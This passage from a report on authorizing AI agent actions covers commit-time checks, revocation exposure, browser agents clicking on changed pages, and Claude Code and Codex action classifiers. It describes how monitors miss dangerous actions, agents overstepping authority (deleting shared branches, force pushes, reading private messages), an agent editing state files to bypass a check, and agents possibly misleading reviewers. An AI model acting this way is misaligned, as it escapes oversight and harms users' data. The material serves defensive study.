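Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, describes a second design, BSC-R, and tested it partly on cases that somebody else had written. When the system first judges an action to be permissible, it issues a witness,

$$w = \mathrm{MAC}_k(a, \pi(z), n).$$

Here *a* is the exact action in a standard form, *z* is the state at that time, and π selects the parts of the state that matter for authorisation, such as the principal, the delegated authority and the policy. The number *n* can be used only once. MAC stands for message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can forge without the secret key *k*. At the commit point, the service recomputes the action and the selected state, compares them with the witness, checks conditions such as revocation, and marks *n* as used in the same step in which the action takes effect.

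Shu took 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents come under attack, and used a separate program to change the state between the judgement and the commit. The change made the action invalid in 4,403 cases. BSC-R blocked all of these actions and allowed the 5,899 that were still valid. A witness that covered only the action let through 60.5 percent of the invalid actions, and one that covered only the state let through 39.0 percent. Shu had discarded an earlier version of this experiment because its validation was circular.

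The outside test used 3,460 scenarios from the developers of another design, CONTINUITY. BSC-R allowed all 700 harmless cases but let through invalid effects in a quarter of the 2,560 attacks. Most failures involved facts outside π, such as where data came from. CONTINUITY blocked every attack, though its own developers wrote the suite. A design with a perfect score on the changes it represents may therefore still miss changes it leaves out, and the same caution applies to CommitGate's results.

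The two designs differ most when one approval replaces another. BSC-R compares the current state with the state on which a specific witness was based. In another of Shu's tests, it rejected every call in which the approval's identity had changed, so a new approval would require a new witness. CommitGate accepts any complete justification that currently holds, so approval 4 can replace approval 3.

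Shu assumes that the service has authoritative data when it commits, while Santos-Grueiro's reservation is meant for approvals that another service holds. Shu describes commit-time authorization as a test of freshness, although its conditions also cover premises, dependencies and the path. Shu reports that a reimplementation called "CommitGuard-faithful" let through 44.5 percent of the attacks. Santos-Grueiro treats CommitGuard-faithful as a version of commit-time authorization and objects that it used a different policy and a different service.

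Both designs must record permanently that a permit has been used, or an agent could use it again after a restart. For BSC-R, creating and checking a witness took a median of 0.087 milliseconds. In a later test that also wrote to the permanent record, the median was 21.1 milliseconds.

### At the start, at each access or at completion

Agents often work through many steps under one approval. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares three points at which a system can check authority during such a workflow: at the start, at each access to data, and on completion, before delivering the result.

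Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarize two confidential files. The agent starts at nine and reads the first file at ten. At half past ten, somebody removes the analyst's access to both files. The agent reads the second file at eleven and delivers the summary at noon.

| Time of the check | First file, 10:00 | Second file, 11:00 | Summary, 12:00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | read | read | delivered |
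| Each access | read | blocked | incomplete or abandoned |
| Completion | read | read | withheld |

A check at the start takes little effort but misses the withdrawal. A check at each access blocks the second file, but the agent is left with half its material and may have to undo earlier steps. If it delivers what it has, the analyst still sees the contents of the first file. A check at completion prevents that, but the agent's work is wasted, and any email it sent along the way has already gone. In this report's terms, the check at completion is an at-action check on the delivery and a post-action check on everything before it.

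Tallam thinks the organisation should choose deliberately when to check, and favours checking at each access as the default for fast agents. An organisation can also combine these times, for example by checking at each access and again before delivery.

A system can also lose a restriction without anyone withdrawing it. Tallam reports that a gateway on a company's AI platform was supposed to limit each session to one workspace. When the gateway failed to connect a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to the user's general access, so later requests reached material outside the workspace. The engineers changed the gateway to fail closed.

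### Exposure after revocation

Many services accept a token, a signed credential that stays valid until it expires, without asking the issuer again. This is quick, but after a revocation the agent can continue until the token runs out. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the exposure as the agent's speed *v* multiplied by the token's lifetime *L*:

$$v \times L.$$

An agent that takes 100 actions a minute can take up to 500 more if its access is revoked just after it is issued a five-minute token, or an average of 250 if the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life. A person who clicks once a minute could take only about five, so a token lifetime that is reasonable for an employee may be far too long for an agent.

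Parakhin compares this with three alternatives. The issuer can send a revocation to everyone who holds a credential, which makes the exposure the agent's speed multiplied by the network delay. The agent's credential can be checked at intervals, which adds the interval to the delay. Or the issuer can limit a credential to *n* actions, after which the agent has to ask for a new one, so the exposure is at most *n* however fast the agent works. The table applies these formulas to a network delay of one second, checks every 30 seconds, and a credential for 20 actions.

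| Method | Exposure at 100 actions a minute | Exposure at 6,000 actions a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-minute token | 500 | 30,000 |
| Check every 30 seconds | about 52 | 3,100 |
| Revocation sent to holders | about 2 | 100 |
| Credential for 20 actions | 20 | 20 |

Sending out the revocation gives the least exposure at the lower speed, provided it reaches everyone, but the limit on actions does better at the higher speed. Parakhin's simulations show a similar reversal. With one fast agent, the limit on actions allowed 50 unauthorised operations, while the token allowed 6,000. With ten slower agents in a simulated bank, the limit allowed 32 on average, the token 30, and sending out the revocation 15. The 120-fold improvement in the fast case follows from the chosen settings, since the limit was set at 50 actions and the token lasted long enough for 6,000.

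A smaller limit means more requests to the issuer. With 50 actions per credential, 2 percent of actions need a renewal, and with 10, 10 percent do. The single-use reservation is the extreme case, since each permit covers one action and also has an expiry time. The count must be stored where the agent can't change it. If several services accept the same credential, they need a shared count, which causes the same delays that brokers face when several servers share one trading limit.

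Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with ten credentials for 20 actions each could take up to 200 actions after a revocation. It also limits the number of actions but not their harm, so a hostile agent could use its last 20 for the most damaging ones available. Revocation also does not remove what the agent has already learned, so an agent that has read 50 customer records may still have their contents after it loses access.

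## Browser and desktop agents acting on a screen that has changed

A service built for approvals can check an agent's request in the same operation that writes the change. Many agents instead use websites and desktop programs through the screen, as a person does. Their clicks identify only a position or a button, so the website receives no record of the facts behind the decision.

Browser and desktop agents work in a loop. The agent takes a screenshot or reads the page's underlying structure, a language model works out the next step, and the agent framework clicks or types. The page can change while the model is working.

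Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use a real desktop. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. These figures are rough because they come from ten tasks with one model, but a new window can appear in tens of milliseconds, well within even the shortest gap.

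Jiang and colleagues found an example on the Forbes homepage. After the agent decides what to click, an advertisement loads on top of the target, so the click opens the advertiser's page. A person would probably have noticed the advertisement and closed it.

They define the fault as follows. Write *s*<sub>c</sub> for the state of the page when the agent observes it, *s*<sub>u</sub> for its state when the action arrives, and Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The fault occurs when

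$$s_c \neq s_u \;\wedge\; \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

The second condition is sufficient by itself, because an action can't refer to two different things in the same state. If the advertisement had loaded in the margin, the page would have changed but the click would still have reached its target.

Suppose a user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs at most 600 dollars. The page shows 500, so the agent decides to buy, but before it clicks, the price rises to 700 and the button stays in the same place. The definition covers this case only if the price counts as part of what the click refers to.

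### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, with nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule, and added five cases on real websites. The changes are of three kinds:

- layout: a pop-up covers a link, a carousel moves on, or a late advertisement pushes an item down the page;
- data: a price, a bid or the number of items in stock changes;
- expiry: a one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) runs out before the agent submits it.

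The real cases include carousels on eBay and Amazon, and a Google Sheets document that several people edit at once. The table shows how many cases led each of ten open-source agents to make the mistake.

| How the agent clicks | Agents | Layout (5 cases) | Data (7 cases) | Expiry (2 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at screen coordinates | 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| on an element in the page's structure | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

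An agent that clicks on an element specifies the link itself, so the click reaches the link even if it has moved and fails if it has been removed. This binds the action to the object, as the remedy for files does. It also has the same limitation, because the price can still change while the button stays the same.

How an agent clicks seems to matter more than what it observes, though the evidence is a single agent, Midscene, which reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates and failed all 14 cases. The test pages are designed to change while the agent is planning, so the results show that agents do not notice such changes, but not how often the changes happen in ordinary use. Some of the real cases are also strict. On Yahoo Finance, the agent fails if Apple's share price has changed by the time it reports it, and a person reading out the price might fail too.

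### Checking the page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues propose a check in which the browser logs changes while the model plans. One of the browser's built-in functions reports changes to the page's structure, its text and selected attributes, such as where a link leads or whether a button is disabled. Another reports changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the click, the framework reads the log. If the log is empty, the click goes ahead; otherwise, the framework cancels the click and alerts the user.

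They added the check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if any of its runs went wrong. The agent failed every case without the check, even when its instructions warned about page changes, and failed none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

But this score only counts wrong actions, so a check that cancelled every click would score just as well. In the password case, the check can stop the agent from submitting an expired password, but the user still isn't logged in.

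For desktop agents, Xu built a similar check that takes a second screenshot just before the click. It cancels the click if a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target looks too different, if more than 0.2 percent of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably, or if a new window has a word such as "warning" in its title. The check takes less than a tenth of a second. Asking a language model to compare the screenshots would take about five seconds, nearly as long as the original gap between screenshot and click.

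Xu's check stopped all 180 actions in tests where something visible had changed. In 45 further tests, the page looked the same but a click would have done something different. The check cancelled only one of those clicks, and that was because of an unrelated animation. A check on the page's structure could detect some changes of this kind, but not a desktop window that covers the browser.

### Why a tenth of a second remains

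In the browser check, about 0.13 seconds pass between the final reading of the log and the click. If the model plans for ten seconds, this makes the gap about 77 times shorter. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to take any value between *a* and *b* seconds, and the page changes once, at a moment fixed in advance. The chance that the change falls within a remaining gap of *w* seconds is then at most

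$$\frac{w}{b-a}.$$

For planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the chance of a change hitting the gap is 0.13/5, or 2.6 percent. Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of timing a change to hit the gap, which succeeded in 2 and 3 of 1,000 trials. A rate of 0.2 percent is reassuring for a single user, but it would still mean 2,000 wrong clicks if a hostile site received a million.

The framework reads the log with one command and clicks with another, so the page can change in between. The log can also lag behind the page, because the browser delivers log entries shortly after the changes they record. The browser treats the agent's clicks and keystrokes like those from any other source, and no standard operation lets the agent pause a page or attach a condition to a click.

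Jiang and colleagues suggest two ways browsers could help prevent an agent from clicking on something that has changed. The agent could ask the browser to freeze a small part of the page briefly. Or it could send a click with a condition, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would click only if the condition still held. The second proposal is similar to the Unix option that creates a file only if it doesn't already exist.

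Building the agent into the browser does not by itself solve the problem. Chromium (2025), the open-source code on which Google's Chrome is based, contains an agent tool with a step called "TimeOfUseValidation". For a click at coordinates, this step tests whether the point still belongs to the same frame (a document displayed inside the page) as in the agent's last observation. It can detect an advertisement that loaded in a separate frame, but not a new price within the same frame. If there is no earlier observation, the tool skips the comparison and continues, and a comment in the code leaves open what it should do instead. The browser then sends the action to the process that runs the page, where the click tool finds the target, rejects it if it is a disabled form control, and otherwise carries out the click in a separate function.

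Even an atomic click would guarantee only what the page displayed. The ticket price on the screen is a copy of the price on the seller's server, which the seller can change before the page updates. If the seller accepted orders with a maximum price, its server could check the price against the 600-dollar limit and make the sale in one transaction, but the agent can't add this protection itself.

### Fusing two tools

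Agents that call tools instead of clicking have a similar gap between calls. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) took 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls, in settings such as banking, travel and Slack messaging. They judged by hand that 56 of them could go wrong if something changed between a call that reads a fact and a later call that relies on it.

They tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans in which the agent checks early and acts later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, perhaps because the tasks already specified most of the steps. The second is a monitor that follows the sequence of tool calls and stops at risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from the tools' descriptions. It detected only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned,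 and 25 percent of those in the benchmark's own solutions.

The third countermeasure fuses a risky pair of tool calls into one tool. Suppose an agent has to post a confidential note in a Slack channel if all the members are employees. Normally, one tool returns the list of members, and the model reads it and writes a second call that posts the note. A client who joins the channel while the model is writing can read the note. A fused tool would fetch the list, check that all the members are employees and post the note without returning to the model. In the Slack tasks, fusing cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

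Lilienthal and Hong describe fused tools as atomic, but a 0.07-second gap remains. Fusing removes the model's delay, but Slack still handles two requests, and someone can join the channel between them. Only Slack could combine the two requests into one. Fusing also requires somebody to write the test as code, because the model no longer sees the member list before the note is sent. This is easy for "all members are employees" but much harder for "nobody in the channel would be upset by this".

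With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, or from about eight to about five of 66 tasks. The starting figure is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable by hand count. It may have come from the monitor, since 14 percent of 55 is also about eight. If so, the true number of vulnerable runs would be much higher.

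### Which changes should cancel an action

The strictest rule, cancelling after any change, can block safe actions because pages often change for harmless reasons. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can set off their check. Xu's limit of 0.2 percent is about 4,100 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, roughly a square 64 pixels wide, so a video playing in a corner could cancel every click. Xu saw no false blocks in 30 harmless runs, but this is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10 percent, and a busier desktop would probably have more false blocks.

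A check can also block clicks when the page has not changed. *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*, a user's bug report about the Cursor code editor, describes a click tool that rejected every click as if the page had changed, even on a static page with a single button. Another tool accepted the same reference for typing into a field.

If the agent responds to a cancelled click by looking again and asking the model again, it may never act. Suppose the model needs ten seconds, and changes that set off the check arrive at random, λ per second on average. An attempt of *T* seconds gets through with probability *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, so the average number of attempts is

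$$e^{\lambda T}.$$

Suppose an agent takes ten seconds per attempt and must start over if a check finds that the screen has changed. If changes come at random, once every five seconds on average, the agent needs about seven attempts, or a little over a minute. At one change every two seconds, it needs about 148 attempts, or 25 minutes. If a carousel moves exactly every five seconds, every attempt fails. Expiring passwords cause the same loop without any check. If each password lasts eight seconds and the agent needs ten to use it, every new password will expire too, and the site may lock the account.

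*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares cancelling an action with two alternatives. In one task, an agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. When the balloon moves, the framework can keep the original click, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or update the click's position without calling the model again. The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B. The last row is a different task, in which the agent types a sign-in code.

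| What changes | Keep | Run the model again | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| balloon drifts at 1 pixel a second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| balloon jumps once and then stays | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the original click would still have hit it, but running the model again made every click miss. Chen and Wang attribute this to the extra delay, which reached 6.1 seconds in their tests, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. Running the model again worked reliably when the screen changed once and then stayed still.

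An update helps only if the decision is still right. In another task, a trading signal reverses while the model is working, so the agent needs a new decision. For the plane ticket, an automatic update could do harm by putting the new price of 700 dollars into the order and buying the ticket anyway.

Whether a change should cancel an action depends on what the decision relied on. The agent would have chosen the balloon wherever it was on the screen, but it chose the ticket because of the price. If the model records "price at most 600" along with the click, the framework can check the new price against that limit without the model. It would go ahead at 550 dollars, cancel at 700, and ignore changes to the carousel.

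It is hard to record everything that mattered to a decision. If the model leaves out that the ticket was refundable, the framework will ignore a change in the refund terms. An approval with an incomplete list of premises has the same weakness. Some decisions, such as choosing a hotel from its reviews, don't reduce to a short condition. Chen and Wang wrote their updates separately for each task, and they note that using another model to work out what to preserve would bring back some of the delay.

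*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) adds new observations to the model's input while the model is still reasoning. In Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a busy road, this lets the agent change its plan before it steps in front of a car. The agent doesn't have to start reasoning again after every change, but the road can still change between the last observation and the step.

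## Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each action

A check on a web page can compare a new ticket price with a written limit of 600 dollars, but nobody can reduce a rule like "do only what the user authorised" to a fixed limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, needs this rule constantly because it works on a developer's own computer. In its auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, evaluates the agent's riskier actions just before they run.

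### Why an exact rule falls short

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can be on the user's own machine or on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones. A ban on deleting shared branches would stop this command, but it would also stop a user who had asked for exactly that deletion. A rule that matches commands would treat both cases the same, because the difference is in what the user said.

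Other rules depend on what a file contains. Developers often write instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated what share of the security rules in such files the product's built-in permission rules could express. An automated count gave 16.6 percent, but a comparison with human labels suggested that the true figure was well below that. Permission rules can't express "Never commit secrets", for example, because they match commands, file paths and web domains and don't inspect a file's contents.

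Claude Code used to leave these judgements to the user, prompting before each command or file edit. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them all off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the classifier in March 2026 as a compromise between prompting for every action and not prompting at all.

### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers, and only the last involves the classifier.

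1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run immediately. So do actions that match a rule the user has written to allow them.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately. The user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project.

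When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs, such as one that permits every command beginning with "python". Otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, a user's rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, and edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even inside the project.

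The second tier checks actions after they happen instead of at the moment they happen. This saves time, and version control makes most source code edits easy to undo. But some project files control things outside the project, and editing one can have the same effect as a command that the classifier would have examined.

For actions in the third tier, the classifier follows a long written instruction that lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, and switching off logs. The instruction also includes a short list of exceptions. Customers can edit both lists and name the servers they trust. The classifier is supposed to evaluate what an action does, however the command is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. Under the instruction, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised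 until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as authorisation.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might mislead the classifier by writing something false, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, because an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

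If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see the results can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic accepted this limitation after trying alternatives. The classifier did worse on the test cases when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

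Claude Code now supplies some facts to the classifier itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic also now includes the contents of CLAUDE.md in the classifier's input. The airline gates similarly got their facts from booking records.

The agent can also delegate part of its task to another agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so they all look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instructions at the handover, when it can still compare them with what the user asked for.

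### Two stages and what they trade

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run, while flagged actions go to the second stage, where the same model gets the same input but is instructed to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The second stage can therefore only clear actions that the first stage flagged, which reduces false blocks but can also let more violations through. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March 2026.

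| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real cases came from Anthropic's own staff. Let *h* be the share of harmless flagged actions that the second stage also blocks, and *d* the same share for the 52 dangerous ones. Then

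$$0.085 \times h = 0.004, \qquad (1 - 0.066) \times d = 1 - 0.17,$$

which gives about 5 percent for *h* and 89 percent for *d*. So the second stage releases 95 percent of the harmless actions it reviews, along with 11 percent of the dangerous ones.

Whether the second stage is worth adding depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If it does so once in every thousand actions, then over 100,000 actions the first stage alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions and miss about 7 dangerous ones. The two stages together would block about 400 harmless actions and miss about 17 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage would therefore prevent about 8,100 false blocks and let through 10 more dangerous actions. If the agent attempted something dangerous once in a hundred actions, the second stage would prevent almost as many false blocks but let through about 100 more dangerous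 actions. A company also has to consider how bad those actions are, since one deleted database could do more harm than 8,000 interruptions.

The 17 percent is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, nine of which make up the 17 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

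### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At a false-block rate of 8.5 percent, harmless actions alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 actions on average. At 0.4 percent, it would take about 5,000 actions.

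In March, Claude Code ended a session running without a user when the session reached either limit. According to *Permission modes*, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. It also refuses an action when the classifier returns no verdict.

A user can clear many of the blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but only if the permission is specific. For example, a force push overwrites a branch's history on the server, so the user has to name the branch, not just say "you can force-push." The permission normally covers a single action, much like the exact binding in commit-time authorization.

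Users can also add restrictions. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has finished. The classifier rereads the conversation to find the restriction each time it judges an action, so the restriction is lost if Claude Code removes that message when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

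### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force push, but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. One user had asked Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt. People speak loosely, and some users who say "clean up the PR" would be happy with a force push.

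Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as its first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 maintenance requests that made the goal clear but left open which targets the agent could touch, how much it could affect, or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

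Part of the reason is the second tier, in which the classifier doesn't evaluate edits inside the project. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. Auto mode did worst when the agent was cleaning up leftover files and resources, missing 92.9 percent of violations. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state. These edits had the same effect as the missing command but bypassed the check, so auto mode lacked complete mediation.

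The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it evaluated. It blocked 29.7 percent of the violations and 31.9 percent of the permitted actions, so it was no more likely to block a violation than a permitted action.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, while Anthropic used cases from ordinary work. Together, the results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely users phrase their requests. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the project.

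Outside researchers can't easily run more tests of this kind. *Ajar* (2026) notes that the classifier is not available separately and that its source is unpublished, so the study had to run it inside Claude Code and get the agent to propose each test action. When the researchers put the instruction to do so in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. The classifier treats the user's words as permission, so a test set up this way may not show how it judges actions the user hasn't asked for.

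### How well people do the same job

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the classifier is safer than a typical user who approves each action. Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran or commissioned all the studies in the report.

In the main study, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in Claude Code. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Readers can work out the full breakdown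 from the overlap that Anthropic reports.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

These testers would have added little as a second check, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on the report in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe but points out that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

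The comparison has limits. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer working with a real database might read more carefully, or less carefully under a deadline. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task, so the classifier had no loosely worded permission to misread, which may explain why it did so much better here than on the ambiguous requests. The study compared only responses to dangerous commands, so it can't show how often testers refused harmless ones.

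The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. On this view, a system that asks five times can be safer than one that asks 300 times, even if the second asks about more of the dangerous actions.

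Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Another reason may be that the prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had allowed everything in advance. Anthropic's figures suggest this is common, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts turned off.

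People do better when they get fewer prompts in plainer language, though still not very well. Yan (2026) ran an independent study with 113 people from outside the software industry, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of the seven. In a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, and a person had approved each one that went ahead.

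Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had assigned that call, but they may have been glad of it, and their approval arguably made it authorised. It is harder to judge the approvals from the roughly one third of that group who let the assistant read private messages.

A third group in Yan's study wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the prompts appeared. Although they saw fewer prompts, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions when asked, more than either of the other groups.

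### When to ask a person

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts to edit. Users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single actions, according to Anthropic. This may mean that people pay more attention to plans, which would be a reason for an agent to ask about the plan and leave single actions to a classifier. A plan comes once, when the user is still thinking about the task, and it describes the work in ordinary language. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show only a raw command on one line, while plans give people much more information.

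Plans and actions differ in how often they deserve rejection, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show how carefully people review each. Most single actions are harmless, so a perfectly careful reviewer might also reject only 3 percent of them. Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. Claude Code's option to reject a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so somebody who wants a different library or a smaller change will choose it. A fair test would plant the same dangerous step in some plans and in some prompts for single actions, then compare how often people notice it.

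Even if people do read plans more carefully, approving a plan is only a check made before the system acts. If the plan is to "remove unused files", the classifier or some other check still has to determine whether each deletion fits it.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

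This comparison covers real work, but users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will more often involve work that can damage a live database, and serious harm will be more common in them even if people and the classifier are equally good at preventing it.

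The flagging could also produce a gap. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and five of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 80 manual sessions and 210 auto-mode sessions, including all ten harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions are

$$\frac{5}{80} \approx 6.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5}{210} \approx 2.4\%,$$

although the two modes are equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out. Randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other would deal with both problems.

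### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, but it relies first on a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files, edit the project and run local commands without review. To do anything outside it, such as reach the internet, the agent must request permission, and a separate agent decides whether to grant it.

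*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with a sample from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 needed review, and with manual approval each would have prompted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

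OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved. Tired users may have approved some requests that deserved refusal, so the remaining 0.9 percent is not quite a false-block rate. The reviewer also caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Its miss rate of 9.7 percent is lower than Anthropic's 17 percent, but Anthropic's cases were real, so the figures don't show which system is better. OpenAI's evidence also comes from the system's own developer.

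OpenAI and Anthropic give the judge different information. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, its reviewer usually receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, so it could confirm that job abc123 belongs to the user, which Anthropic's classifier can't do from the tool calls alone. The drawback is that OpenAI's reviewer reads text that the agent or a stranger may have written to justify the action.

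After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. It ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer evaluates it again and can still refuse. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes and evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox. Like Anthropic's classifier, it misses harmful edits inside the project.

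### Google's semantic governance policies

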